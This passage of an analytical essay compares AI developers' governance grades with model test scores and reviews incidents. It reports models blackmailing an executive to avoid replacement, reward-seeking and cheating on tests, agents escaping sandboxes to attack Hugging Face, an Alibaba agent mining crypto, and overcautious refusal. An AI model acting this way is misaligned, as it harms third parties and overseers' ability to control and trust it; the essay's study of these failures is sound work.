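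Reporting laws make it riskier to hide a known incident, but a company that monitors its models poorly will know of fewer incidents to report. Employers also often ignore reporting duties under workplace safety law. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2021) estimated that they filed the required injury summaries for only 46 percent of workplaces in 2018. Regulators will notice a missing report more easily among a handful of AI developers than among 459,000 workplaces, but this will not help them notice an incident that the developer itself missed.

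Independent audits could help with that, depending on what auditors examine. A contractor that analyzed OSHA's audits of injury logs for 2003 to 2005 found the logs more than 90 percent accurate. But GAO notes that the auditors relied mainly on documents from the employers. They interviewed workers in only about half of the audits, usually about two years after the injuries. Auditors who read only an AI developer's incident reports would likewise miss incidents that the developer overlooked. To find those incidents, they would need to search the logs of what the developer's models did and talk to the engineers who run the models.

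### Outcomes that are harder to hide

A company can hardly hide a death, a large fire or an aircraft crash, because families, police and insurers know about it. Lesser injuries are easier to leave out of the records. Between 2002 and 2007, the recorded rate of nonfatal injuries and illnesses at American workplaces fell from 5.3 to 4.2 per 100 full-time workers, according to GAO, while the death rate stayed about the same. The death rate therefore does not support the idea that work became safer overall. Employers may have become better at preventing lesser injuries, or they may have recorded fewer of them.

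But deaths, like disasters, are usually too rare to be useful for comparing individual organizations. If one in 50 failures at the two invented plants killed someone, the safer plant would by chance have at least as many deaths as the riskier one in about two years out of five.

Airlines illustrate both problems. NEXTOR (1997), an aviation research center, reports that accidents and incidents per flight doubled on American domestic routes between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s, while a passenger's risk of dying fell by two-thirds. Among major American airlines from 1990 to early 1996, those with more incidents had a slightly lower passenger death risk, with a correlation of −0.10. The correlation was −0.34 for serious accidents alone, even though airlines can't easily hide them. Chance is the most likely reason, because the country had only about ten major airlines and a few crashes largely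 determined their death rates.

Automatic physical measurements, such as those of reactor shutdowns and chemical impurities in the 2010 nuclear survey, avoid much of the problem and provide more data. Recalls, employees' complaints and minor spills are more vulnerable to it because they depend on somebody deciding to act or report.

For AI models, the closest equivalent is a standard test that outsiders run in the same way on every developer's model. The Future of Life Institute uses several, including two from Stanford and a set from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. A developer can't improve its score by testing or publishing less, but it can train a model to do well on a published test. A model that recognizes a test may also behave better than it would in ordinary use. Outsiders usually can't test experimental models, like those behind the Hugging Face attack, because they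 don't have access to them.

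## AI developers' governance grades compared with tests of their models

Outsiders who run the same tests on every developer's models can check whether better-governed developers get better results. Researchers have made similar comparisons for hospitals and nuclear plants, but with far more organizations. The broadest source of both governance ratings and test results for AI developers is the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, whose Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies.

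### How the index grades companies

The index has 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. The institute collected evidence up to June 3, 2026, mostly from public documents and news reports, and added survey answers from five of the companies. Seven outside experts then gave each company a letter grade in each domain, though not every expert graded every domain. Each expert chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 2.66, and Mistral the lowest, 0.33.

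The governance domain has only four indicators. One is whether a company's legal structure lets it put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and a trust whose five members have no financial stake in the company can choose a growing share of its board. A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI's for-profit company. xAI gave up its status as a benefit corporation in May 2024 but claimed that status in court a year later. The other six are ordinary for-profit companies. The remaining three indicators are whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is, and whether employees can raise concerns safely in practice.

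The governance grade mostly reflects a company's ownership and how it treats employees who speak up, so it leaves out most of the lapses closest to engineering, such as skipped tests, though the index covers some of these in other domains. In other industries, boards and owners were weak or inconsistent predictors of technical faults, so there was little reason to expect this grade to predict much about AI models.

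### Whistleblowing policies and track records

The institute scored each whistleblowing policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, such as whether employees can report anonymously and whether the policy protects people who report violations of a safety framework. Anthropic averaged 5.7, Google 5.6, OpenAI 5.4 and Meta 4.7. No other company scored above 1.0.

Companies with good policies did not reliably have good track records. Reviewers found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. Meta, the clearest case, has enforced a non-disparagement agreement against a former director who wrote a memoir about the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. OpenAI fired an executive who had opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT, though the company said the reason was sexual discrimination. Alibaba, whose policy scored only 0.5, dismissed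 an employee in 2021 after she publicly accused her manager of sexual assault.

This looks like decoupling, but most of the listed cases don't involve faults in a model, so they provide little evidence of what happens to an engineer who reports one. Some are also disputed, and a British employment tribunal dismissed a claim of retaliation against Google.

Companies with weak policies may look better than they should. The index found no public record of retaliation at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, which had some of the lowest policy scores. There may have been no retaliation at these companies, or journalists may not have heard about it.

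The policy scores also partly reflect how much each company cooperated with the institute, because the institute gave zero points wherever it had no information. Google and Meta do not publish a full whistleblowing policy, and their scores rely partly on survey answers that the institute could not verify.

### Ratings that influence one another

Several other groups rate AI developers. SaferAI, a nonprofit, ranks companies' safety frameworks, AI Lab Watch tracked what companies do to avert extreme risks, and Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measured how much developers disclose. Agreement between these ratings and the Future of Life Institute's grades is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade safety frameworks, and AI Lab Watch's list of publications for part of its grades on existential safety. The institute's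 reviewers did their own scoring but judged much of the same material.

The halo effect can also make a company's grades within a single index agree. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920, after finding that officers' ratings of soldiers' intelligence, physique, leadership and character agreed more closely than seemed plausible. An officer who thought well of a man apparently rated him highly on everything. A reviewer who thinks of Anthropic as careful might likewise give it better grades for both its whistleblowing policy and its risk assessments, even if the evidence on one is mediocre.

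The index's grades are consistent with this. The rank correlations between the governance grades and the grades in the other five domains range from 0.83 to 0.93, where 1 means that two measures put the companies in the same order. The institute did not calculate these correlations or the others given below between its grades and scores; they come from ranking its published figures. Correlations this high are unusual. In the 2010 survey of American nuclear plants, the safety-culture score had no correlation stronger than 0.45 with any measure of performance.

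Real differences between companies could also produce high correlations between grades. A company with money and a large safety staff can write a good whistleblowing policy, run more tests and publish longer reports. Readers can't distinguish this from a halo effect using the grades alone, so it is better to compare governance grades with scores that no reviewer assigned.

### Governance grades and model scores

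The index includes scores from tests that Stanford and the Center for AI Safety run on developers' models. Stanford's HELM Safety combines five tests, which cover harmful requests, attempts to trick a model into answering them, and social bias. The table also includes three tests from the Center for AI Safety. MASK measures how readily a model lies under pressure, Machiavelli measures deception in text-based games, and TextQuests measures needless harm in text adventures. Meta got a D+ for governance, but its newest model had no results on any of these tests.

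| Developer | Governance grade | HELM Safety (higher is better) | MASK (lower is better) | Machiavelli (lower is better) | TextQuests (lower is better) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | B | 0.96 | 17.1 | 56.0 | 20.8 |
| OpenAI | C | 0.97 | 9.9 | 52.0 | 24.4 |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 0.87 | 53.8 | 55.7 | 18.8 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | 0.98 | 38.5 | 60.1 | 17.2 |
| xAI | F | 0.87 | 48.3 | 53.7 | 3.9 |
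| DeepSeek | F | 0.80 | 32.6 | 54.6 | 26.2 |
| Z.ai | F | 0.81 | 15.8 | 56.6 | 22.0 |
| Mistral | F | 0.67 | 58.6 | 66.1 | 19.5 |

Governance grades and HELM Safety scores have a rank correlation of about 0.72. Taken at face value, this is much stronger than most links researchers have found in other industries.

The result depends heavily on the 0.00 that Google's model scored on BBQ, the multiple-choice test of social bias. Google's average of 0.87 is correct only if that zero is left out, although every other company's average includes BBQ. Counting the zero lowers Google's average to 0.70 and the rank correlation to about 0.49. BBQ questions have three possible answers, so guessing would get about a third of them right. The zero is therefore more likely to come from answers in a format the scoring software did not recognize than from extreme bias. Mistral's 0.14 is also below what guessing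 would produce, but it counts toward Mistral's average. Dropping BBQ for all eight companies, which treats them equally, gives a correlation of about 0.58.

Most of the correlation comes from the gap between the four companies with an F and the four with better grades. Among the four with better grades, the correlation is −0.4, because Alibaba has the worst governance grade and the best HELM score. The grades are therefore no help in choosing among these four. The negative correlation isn't evidence that good governance makes models worse, because with only four companies a single change of order can reverse the sign.

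Eight companies are too few to show how strongly governance grades and test results are related, or whether they are related at all. A rank correlation across eight companies has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant, so even 0.72 falls just short. The true value could plausibly be anywhere from about zero to 0.95, a range that includes the modest correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 typical of other industries.

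The governance grades and test scores also aren't fully independent. The institute gave its reviewers the complete evidence file, including the test scores, before they graded anything. A reviewer impressed by a model's results might have graded the company's governance more generously.

Even a firm correlation would not show that governance made the models safer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can afford both lawyers who write policies and engineers who train models to refuse harmful requests, so money could be a common cause of good governance and good test results. A sample of eight companies is too small to adjust for differences in money, staff or the models' general ability.

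### What refusal tests measure

HELM Safety is also a poor measure of alignment. Most of its tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests, such as for help with fraud. A model could refuse every such request and still have an alignment failure, such as cheating on programming tasks or lying about having finished them.

A model can also get a low refusal score without an alignment failure. If a developer wants its model to answer questions about dangerous chemistry, the model will score low by doing exactly what the developer intended, though the developer's choice may be irresponsible.

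A model can also get a high refusal score by being too cautious. On AIR-Bench, another Stanford test, a model's score is the share of improper requests that it refuses. Z.ai's model had the best score of the eight, 0.94. It also had by far the worst score, 0.46, on XSTest, which checks whether a model balances safety with helpfulness. Its high AIR-Bench score may therefore come partly from refusing too readily.

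For some developers, a model's refusals are a poor guide to how people will use it. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral publish the weights of their most advanced models without protections against tampering, so anyone with the right skills can retrain these models to stop refusing. This risk comes from how the developer releases the model, and tests of the original model don't measure it.

The Center for AI Safety chose tests whose results don't automatically improve as models become more capable. Several of them come closer to measuring alignment than tests of refusal do. The table below gives the rank correlation between governance grades and results on each available test. A positive number means companies with better grades tended to have better results.

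| Test | What it measures | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---:|
| Agent Red Teaming | Resistance to misuse and to hidden malicious instructions | 0.87 |
| HELM Safety | Mostly refusal of harmful requests | 0.72 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Whether confidence matches accuracy | 0.66 |
| TrustLLM | Truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, ethics and robustness | 0.65 |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Refusal of hazardous virology questions | 0.51 |
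| MASK | Honesty under pressure | 0.36 |
| AIR-Bench | Refusal of requests that break laws or policies | 0.31 |
| Machiavelli | Deception in text-based games | 0.22 |
| TextQuests | Needless harm in text adventures | −0.06 |

The three tests that come closest to measuring alignment, MASK, Machiavelli and TextQuests, have three of the four weakest correlations with governance grades. On MASK, Z.ai's model lied less readily than Anthropic's, although Z.ai has an F for governance, and Google's model did almost as badly as Mistral's. The strongest correlation is for resistance to attack, which depends on safeguards a company can build if it spends enough.

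A plausible explanation is that governance grades are correlated more with investment in safeguards than with the model's own dispositions. But this pattern emerged only after nine correlations were calculated, each from seven or eight companies, and the differences between them could easily be due to chance. Games are also an imperfect substitute for real work, so xAI's TextQuests score of 3.9, though far better than any other, is not enough to conclude that Grok is the least harmful model.

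### Tests that developers ran on one another's models

Other researchers have built scenarios that give models an opportunity to act against their developers' intentions. In June 2025, Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, which tested 16 models from several developers. Each model acted as an email assistant at a fictional company, and emails in its inbox showed that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. The researchers counted how often each model blackmailed the executive over the affair to prevent the replacement.

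Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 did so 96 percent of the time, as did Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. The rate was 80 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Better governance grades did not correspond to lower rates. The developer with the best grade a year later tied for the highest rate, and two developers with an F had lower rates. But Anthropic developed the scenario while studying its own models, so the scenario may have been especially likely to produce this behavior in Claude.

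Models from the same company also differed greatly. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 resorted to blackmail 80 percent of the time. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often misunderstood the original scenario, so Anthropic gave them a modified one, in which they resorted to blackmail 9 percent and 1 percent of the time, respectively. The change of scenario makes the comparison rough, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap between 80 percent and 1 percent. OpenAI's governance can't explain these differences, because it released all three models within months of one another under the same board and policies.

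That summer, Anthropic and OpenAI also ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models and published the results in August. Anthropic concluded that o3 and o4-mini were at least as well aligned as its own models. It was more worried about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which cooperated more readily with harmful requests. Every model except o3 sometimes flattered users or agreed with them when it should not have.

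OpenAI found that Claude models were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's instructions conflicted with them, but less good than o3 and o4-mini at resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards. On difficult factual questions, Claude declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while OpenAI's models answered more often but also made up more information. The ranking depended on the test. Since each company tested its competitor with its own methods, the results that favored the competitor are probably the most credible.

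In October 2025, Anthropic released Petri, a tool that automates this kind of audit. One AI model plays the user and invents a situation to try to draw out bad behavior from the model under test, and another scores the transcript. Anthropic tried it on 14 models with 111 scenarios. Its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best overall result, narrowly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, deceived users at worrying rates.

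Petri's ranking matches the governance grades more closely than the blackmail results do. But Anthropic may have ranked well because it was already using automated audits to assess its own models before release, which gave it opportunities to fix the behaviors that Petri tests for. An independent group would have to repeat the audit with its own scenarios and scoring to determine whether this explains the match.

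Newer results are also mixed. OpenAI has the second-best governance grade in the index, and its GPT-5.5 model had the best honesty score on MASK. But *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) reports that when METR, an independent evaluator, tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in 2026, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some tasks, the model hid code in its submissions that would reveal the tests it had to pass.

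### Shared training methods and shared faults

Better governance may make little difference to some faults because developers train their models in similar ways. They all use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, an automated grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Graders can reward the wrong behavior. For example, one that checks only whether a program passes its tests will reward a program that passes by cheating. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* reports that models write the expected test answers directly into their code and play down problems with their work. It describes such behavior as routine among current AIs rather than the fault of one careless company.

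A deeper fault is reward-seeking, in which a model learns to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and a well-aligned model behave the same way when the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI distinguished the two by changing what models believed about their graders.

Researchers made two copies of the same model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewarded completing the task while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then attempted a programming task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Since the copies differed only in these beliefs, any difference in how often they broke the promise showed whether they were following the grader or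 the leaders.

The researchers used this indirect method for two reasons. A model that reads about the grader's preference in its instructions may suspect a test. And a model that learns only what the grader wants may assume that users want the same thing, so it could follow the grader while trying to be helpful. Setting the grader's preference against that of the company's leaders removes that ambiguity. The researchers also checked the method on three models, each trained to please a different target (a grader, users or OpenAI's leaders), and it identified the right target each time.

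They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during reinforcement learning. An early version broke its promise 40 percent of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task, and 24 percent when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 percent. Believing that the grader rewarded completing the task rather than honesty about doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by almost 70 in the late one. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions also tended to side more with the grader on neutral matters of coding style.

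OpenAI had given these versions no safety training, so the figures don't describe the released o3. But they suggest that ordinary capability training can produce reward-seeking even when nobody breaks a rule or ignores a warning. Højmark and colleagues also describe signs of reward-seeking in Anthropic's models. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check, and in about 5 percent of sampled attempts at training tasks, the model's internal activity showed awareness of a grader that it never mentioned.

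Anthropic and OpenAI have the two best governance grades, which is some evidence that good governance does not prevent the fault. The fault may still be more common at developers that publish less.

### How training spreads a trait

Two papers from late 2026 give this argument a mathematical form. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, showed that the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution, also describes how traits spread during reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, the equation is

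change in a trait's frequency = covariance of the trait with reward ÷ average reward.

The covariance is positive if attempts that show the trait tend to earn more reward than average. Suppose a model thinks about its grader in 20 of 100 attempts. Those attempts succeed 60 percent of the time and the others 40 percent, giving 12 successes with the trait and 32 without it. If training makes the model imitate its successes, the trait will appear in 12 of every 44 attempts, or 27 percent, after one round. The trait spreads because it happens to accompany success, even though nobody chose to reward it. Soubki and colleagues call this "hitchhiking." When they trained language models, the equation's estimates closely matched the changes they observed.

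Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) similarly aims to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research co-wrote it, so competing companies evidently regard this as a shared problem. Its framework quantifies these pressures so that researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. *Physics of RL* uses a deliberately simple mathematical model to explore the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In its calculations, sufficiently varied training can make thinking about reward dominant even if an AI model rarely thinks about reward at the start.

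Corporate structure is not a variable in these equations, so a nonprofit and a for-profit company that used the same tasks and graders on the same model should get the same traits. If every developer's models had a fault to the same degree, a governance lapse would have a likelihood ratio of 1 for that fault. Outsiders would have good reason to worry about the fault in a badly governed developer's models, but no more reason than with any other developer's.

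However, developers don't all use the same tasks and graders. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to reproduce the o3 result with Olmo 3, an open model whose developer has published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow, or o3's may have been unusual. Either way, reinforcement learning does not always produce reward-seeking, and what a developer does during training matters.

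Developers can also counteract bad traits. OpenAI mixed a small amount of data on beneficial traits, such as concern for human welfare, into a model's training. The model became more truthful, more open to correction, and better on dozens of separate evaluations, including tests of deception and of cheating for reward. Governance could still affect alignment through a company's decisions to pay for such work and to delay a release if the work fails.

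The shared-methods argument is therefore stronger against the belief that a well-governed developer's models must be safe than against the belief that governance makes some difference. MASK scores range from 9.9 to 58.6, so developers with broadly similar methods still produce models that differ greatly in honesty, but those differences don't follow the governance grades closely.

Reward-seeking could also make the test scores misleading. A model that tries to please graders will behave well on an alignment test if it recognizes the test and guesses what the testers want. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 noticed that users' preferences in a task conflicted with a grader's, treated this as a test, and wrote the code that users would prefer. They picked the example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But GPT-5.5 also has the best MASK score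 of the eight models, and that score can't show how honest the model would be if it thought nobody was checking.

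## Incidents at AI developers and the governance lapses around them

The public record of AI developers' failures consists of individual cases, like the accident inquiries in older industries. It has the same main weakness, which is that cases are included because something went wrong. Developers that disclose more also supply more of the cases. A case can still show whether a documented decision connects a governance lapse to a fault in a model, but for several of the most notorious lapses, nobody has found such a decision.

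### OpenAI's board crisis and exit agreements

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days under a mostly new board. OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the episode. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firing resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to fire Altman, said in May 2024 that he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

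Both accounts could be true, because directors can distrust what a chief executive tells them about safety without knowing of any unsafe product. Nobody has traced a fault in an OpenAI model to the crisis. The crisis may have affected safety more slowly, by removing directors who challenged management, but that is a guess.

In May 2024 Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he was a leader of the team that studied how to control AI systems smarter than people. He wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. It disbanded the team after Leike left. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had much more to do. Leike's complaint about computing power is more informative than the board crisis, because a safety team needs computing power to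 run experiments. But his team worked mainly on future systems, so the shortage is weak evidence about the safety of the models OpenAI was selling at the time.

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. Altman said that he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision, and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's equity. The company then released most former employees from the agreement. Because the agreements gave some former staff a large financial reason to say nothing, the lack of criticism from them before May 2024 was less reassuring than an outsider might have thought. The agreements did not introduce a fault into any model.

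Another decision that spring concerned safety testing itself. The Washington Post reported that before OpenAI launched GPT-4o on May 13, safety staff were under pressure to finish testing for catastrophic risks in about a week. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. The tests are not known to have missed any catastrophic risk.

### Testers' doubts about GPT-4o

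OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. OpenAI has since described its decision to release the update.

OpenAI explained on May 2 that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. The results of its standard tests and of a trial with a small group of users were good. Some expert testers had said the model's behavior seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and went ahead with the launch because of the positive results. It later called this "the wrong call" and said that concerns about a model's behavior would in future be enough to block a launch.

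Nobody at OpenAI seems to have broken a rule. The release process gave measurements more weight than the testers' judgment, and the measurements didn't cover the trait that went wrong. The testers' doubts were also vague, and other releases may have gone well despite similar comments. In its survey answers to the Future of Life Institute, OpenAI fairly cites the withdrawal as a successful use of its ability to roll back a model worldwide. But the rollback limited the harm after the release process had already failed.

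In a more serious case, staff gave a much clearer warning. The Future of Life Institute cites reports that 12 OpenAI employees flagged a ChatGPT user's conversations as a sign of imminent danger to others and recommended telling the Canadian police. The company allegedly rejected the recommendation and only banned the account. Eight months later the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, after opening a second account that OpenAI did not detect. OpenAI first said that the conversations had not met its threshold of a credible or imminent plan. Altman later apologized, and the company loosened its criteria for contacting the police. If the reports are accurate, managers set aside a warning from people who had seen the evidence. But their mistake concerned a dangerous user, so it is only indirect evidence of how OpenAI handles faults in its models.

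### Warnings before the attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the best documented of these cases, because OpenAI published a technical report that dates most of the decisions. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI meant to isolate them from the internet and, in these tests, from one another. The agents got around both restrictions by using a shared internal service for installing software as a message board and a route to the internet, and OpenAI had several chances to notice.

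| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff or systems noticed | What the company did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July 5 incident did not grasp the significance |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to an ExploitGym test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
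| July 5 | The shared service had crashed, and responders found that it had been taken over | Staff took it offline, rebuilt it and blocked the known flaws |
| July 7 | | Cybersecurity tests resumed |
| July 17 | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data was affected |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led responders to the agents' activity | OpenAI stopped the tests and told Hugging Face |

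The agents were back on the internet by July 8 and broke into Hugging Face's systems between July 11 and 13. The advice of June 27 therefore connects the way OpenAI ran its tests to the attack. It may not have been the decisive mistake, however. On July 5 responders found that the shared service had been fully taken over, a much worse problem, and OpenAI still restarted the tests two days later. Staff had repaired the flaws they knew about but had not dealt with the agents' tendency to look for new ones.

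This resembles what happened at Davis-Besse, where people knew of each warning sign but did not put them together. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that it did not yet understand what the message board and the internet access implied for containment or alignment. It concedes in its technical report that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." Hindsight is a problem here because a company that runs tests on this scale must get many alerts that come to nothing. But the June 27 responders had already traced the activity to the agents, so they had more evidence than an unexplained alarm provides.

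OpenAI also had a gap in its monitoring. It used automated monitors to check models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior, but had concentrated them on internal coding work rather than research tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, because the company improved its tools after learning what to look for.

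These decisions better explain how the agents reached Hugging Face than why they tried. The main model involved had learned to cheat during training. In one task, an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software copied the original instead and was rewarded. OpenAI later found that this kind of behavior had increased over a training run that contributed to the model. The test made matters worse, because no OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The loss of Columbia similarly had both technical and managerial causes.

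OpenAI also made the deliberate and fairly ordinary decision to turn off many of its usual safeguards, so that the test would measure everything the models could do. In later experiments, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products cut the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Testing without safeguards is defensible if the test environment can contain the models, but by July 5 OpenAI had good evidence that this environment could not.

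### What METR and California could examine

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying the agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. The agents seem mainly to have wanted to learn how the test was scored. They wrongly believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, so much of the attack was useless even to them. Some recognized that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and joined in anyway.

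This is strong evidence of an alignment failure, and it does not depend on OpenAI's description of the agents' behavior. But the investigation did not cover OpenAI's own inquiry, its planned fixes or earlier incidents in training. The researchers did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. The account of who saw what in May and June therefore comes only from OpenAI.

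METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove any non-public information. Wijk and colleagues say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They also admit that some of their editorial judgments took into account a worry that harsh treatment would discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks a thorough investigation would need the right to interview staff, run the models and search the training data. Interviews would matter most for judging OpenAI's governance, since investigators can't learn from the agents' transcripts why the on-call staff let the test continue.

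California's November suit is about those decisions. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit appears to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He added that OpenAI had published detailed reports, including independent ones, and strengthened its safeguards.

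The complaint and OpenAI's report differ on how OpenAI discovered its loss of control. The California Attorney General writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of it only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI reports that an internal alert on July 19 started its investigation, and that it contacted Hugging Face the next day after finding stolen credentials. In either account, OpenAI missed the attack while it was happening, since KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reports that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI made the connection.

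The state's complaint alleges that, since the attack, OpenAI and others have identified similar attacks by OpenAI's agents, including on foreign government databases that hold health information. This is the complaint's most useful allegation for judging OpenAI's engineering, because repeated escapes are better evidence of a weak process than a single one. OpenAI's reply is still partly right, because other developers' models cheat too, and there are no comparable counts of their escapes.

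OpenAI stopped all training of the main model on July 25. In August it said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research systems, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026). It has also told staff to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, and it is clarifying who has authority to stop a test. Those rules would probably have changed the outcome on June 27, but they would not remove the models' tendency to cheat. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers do not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents.

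### Grok's instructions and images

xAI blamed its chatbot's best-known failures of 2025 on changes to Grok's instructions or code, not on the underlying model. In February, Grok had instructions to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. An xAI executive said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone. On May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had altered its instructions in violation of company policy and had circumvented the required review. It promised to publish the instructions, prevent unreviewed changes and monitor Grok around the clock.

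Less than two months later, on July 8, Grok praised Hitler. This time xAI blamed a code update, active for 16 hours, that had led Grok to echo extremist posts by users. The faulty instructions included one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

If xAI's account of the May incident is true, it is the clearest case here of a skipped review directly causing a fault. Outsiders can't check the account, and blaming one person's change protects the reputation of the model and its managers. But xAI's explanations, even if true, still reflect poorly on the company, because they mean that changes to Grok's instructions or code reached the public without adequate checks three times in about five months, the third time after xAI had promised to fix the process.

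xAI released Grok 4 the day after the Hitler posts, without the usual safety report. Critics naturally put the two events together, but the missing report concerned a new model and could not have caused the posts. At most, both may have come from the same haste.

In January 2026 Grok produced sexualized images of real people. The Future of Life Institute cites researchers' estimate of about 3 million such images in less than two weeks, including about 23,000 of children. xAI responded on January 4 by warning users that it would hold them responsible for illegal content. On January 15 it said it had blocked the Grok account on X from editing photos to put real people in revealing clothing, but investigators found Grok's separate app still made such images. Three teenagers sued in March.

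This was a technical failure but not obviously an alignment failure, since Grok was doing what users asked. xAI had chosen to offer a "spicy" mode for sexual content the previous August, so the risk was easy to foresee. We have no record of someone inside the company raising the problem and being overruled. xAI's slow and partial repair is better documented, and is a bad sign by itself.

According to the Future of Life Institute, court filings unsealed in January 2026 in New Mexico's case against Meta allege that Mark Zuckerberg approved minors' access to chatbot companions for romantic and sexual purposes despite repeated warnings from the company's integrity staff. Meta called the state's portrayal inaccurate and based on selected documents. A jury later found Meta liable for misleading consumers about safety and endangering children, with $375 million in penalties. The verdict covered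 Meta's platforms generally, so it does not establish who made which decisions about the chatbots.

### Alibaba's unauthorized agent

Alibaba's incident resembles Hugging Face's more than Grok's. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by the team that built an AI agent called ROME, describes how the agent reached outside its test environment during training. It probed internal networks, opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used Alibaba's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had asked it to do any of this, and its tasks didn't require it.

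The researchers learned of the violations from the company's cloud firewall. They first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside attacker. When the violations continued, they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the alerts coincided with periods when the agent was running code. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that the researchers then tightened the restrictions on the model. They also created examples of safe behavior and tasks containing hidden security traps to use in further training.

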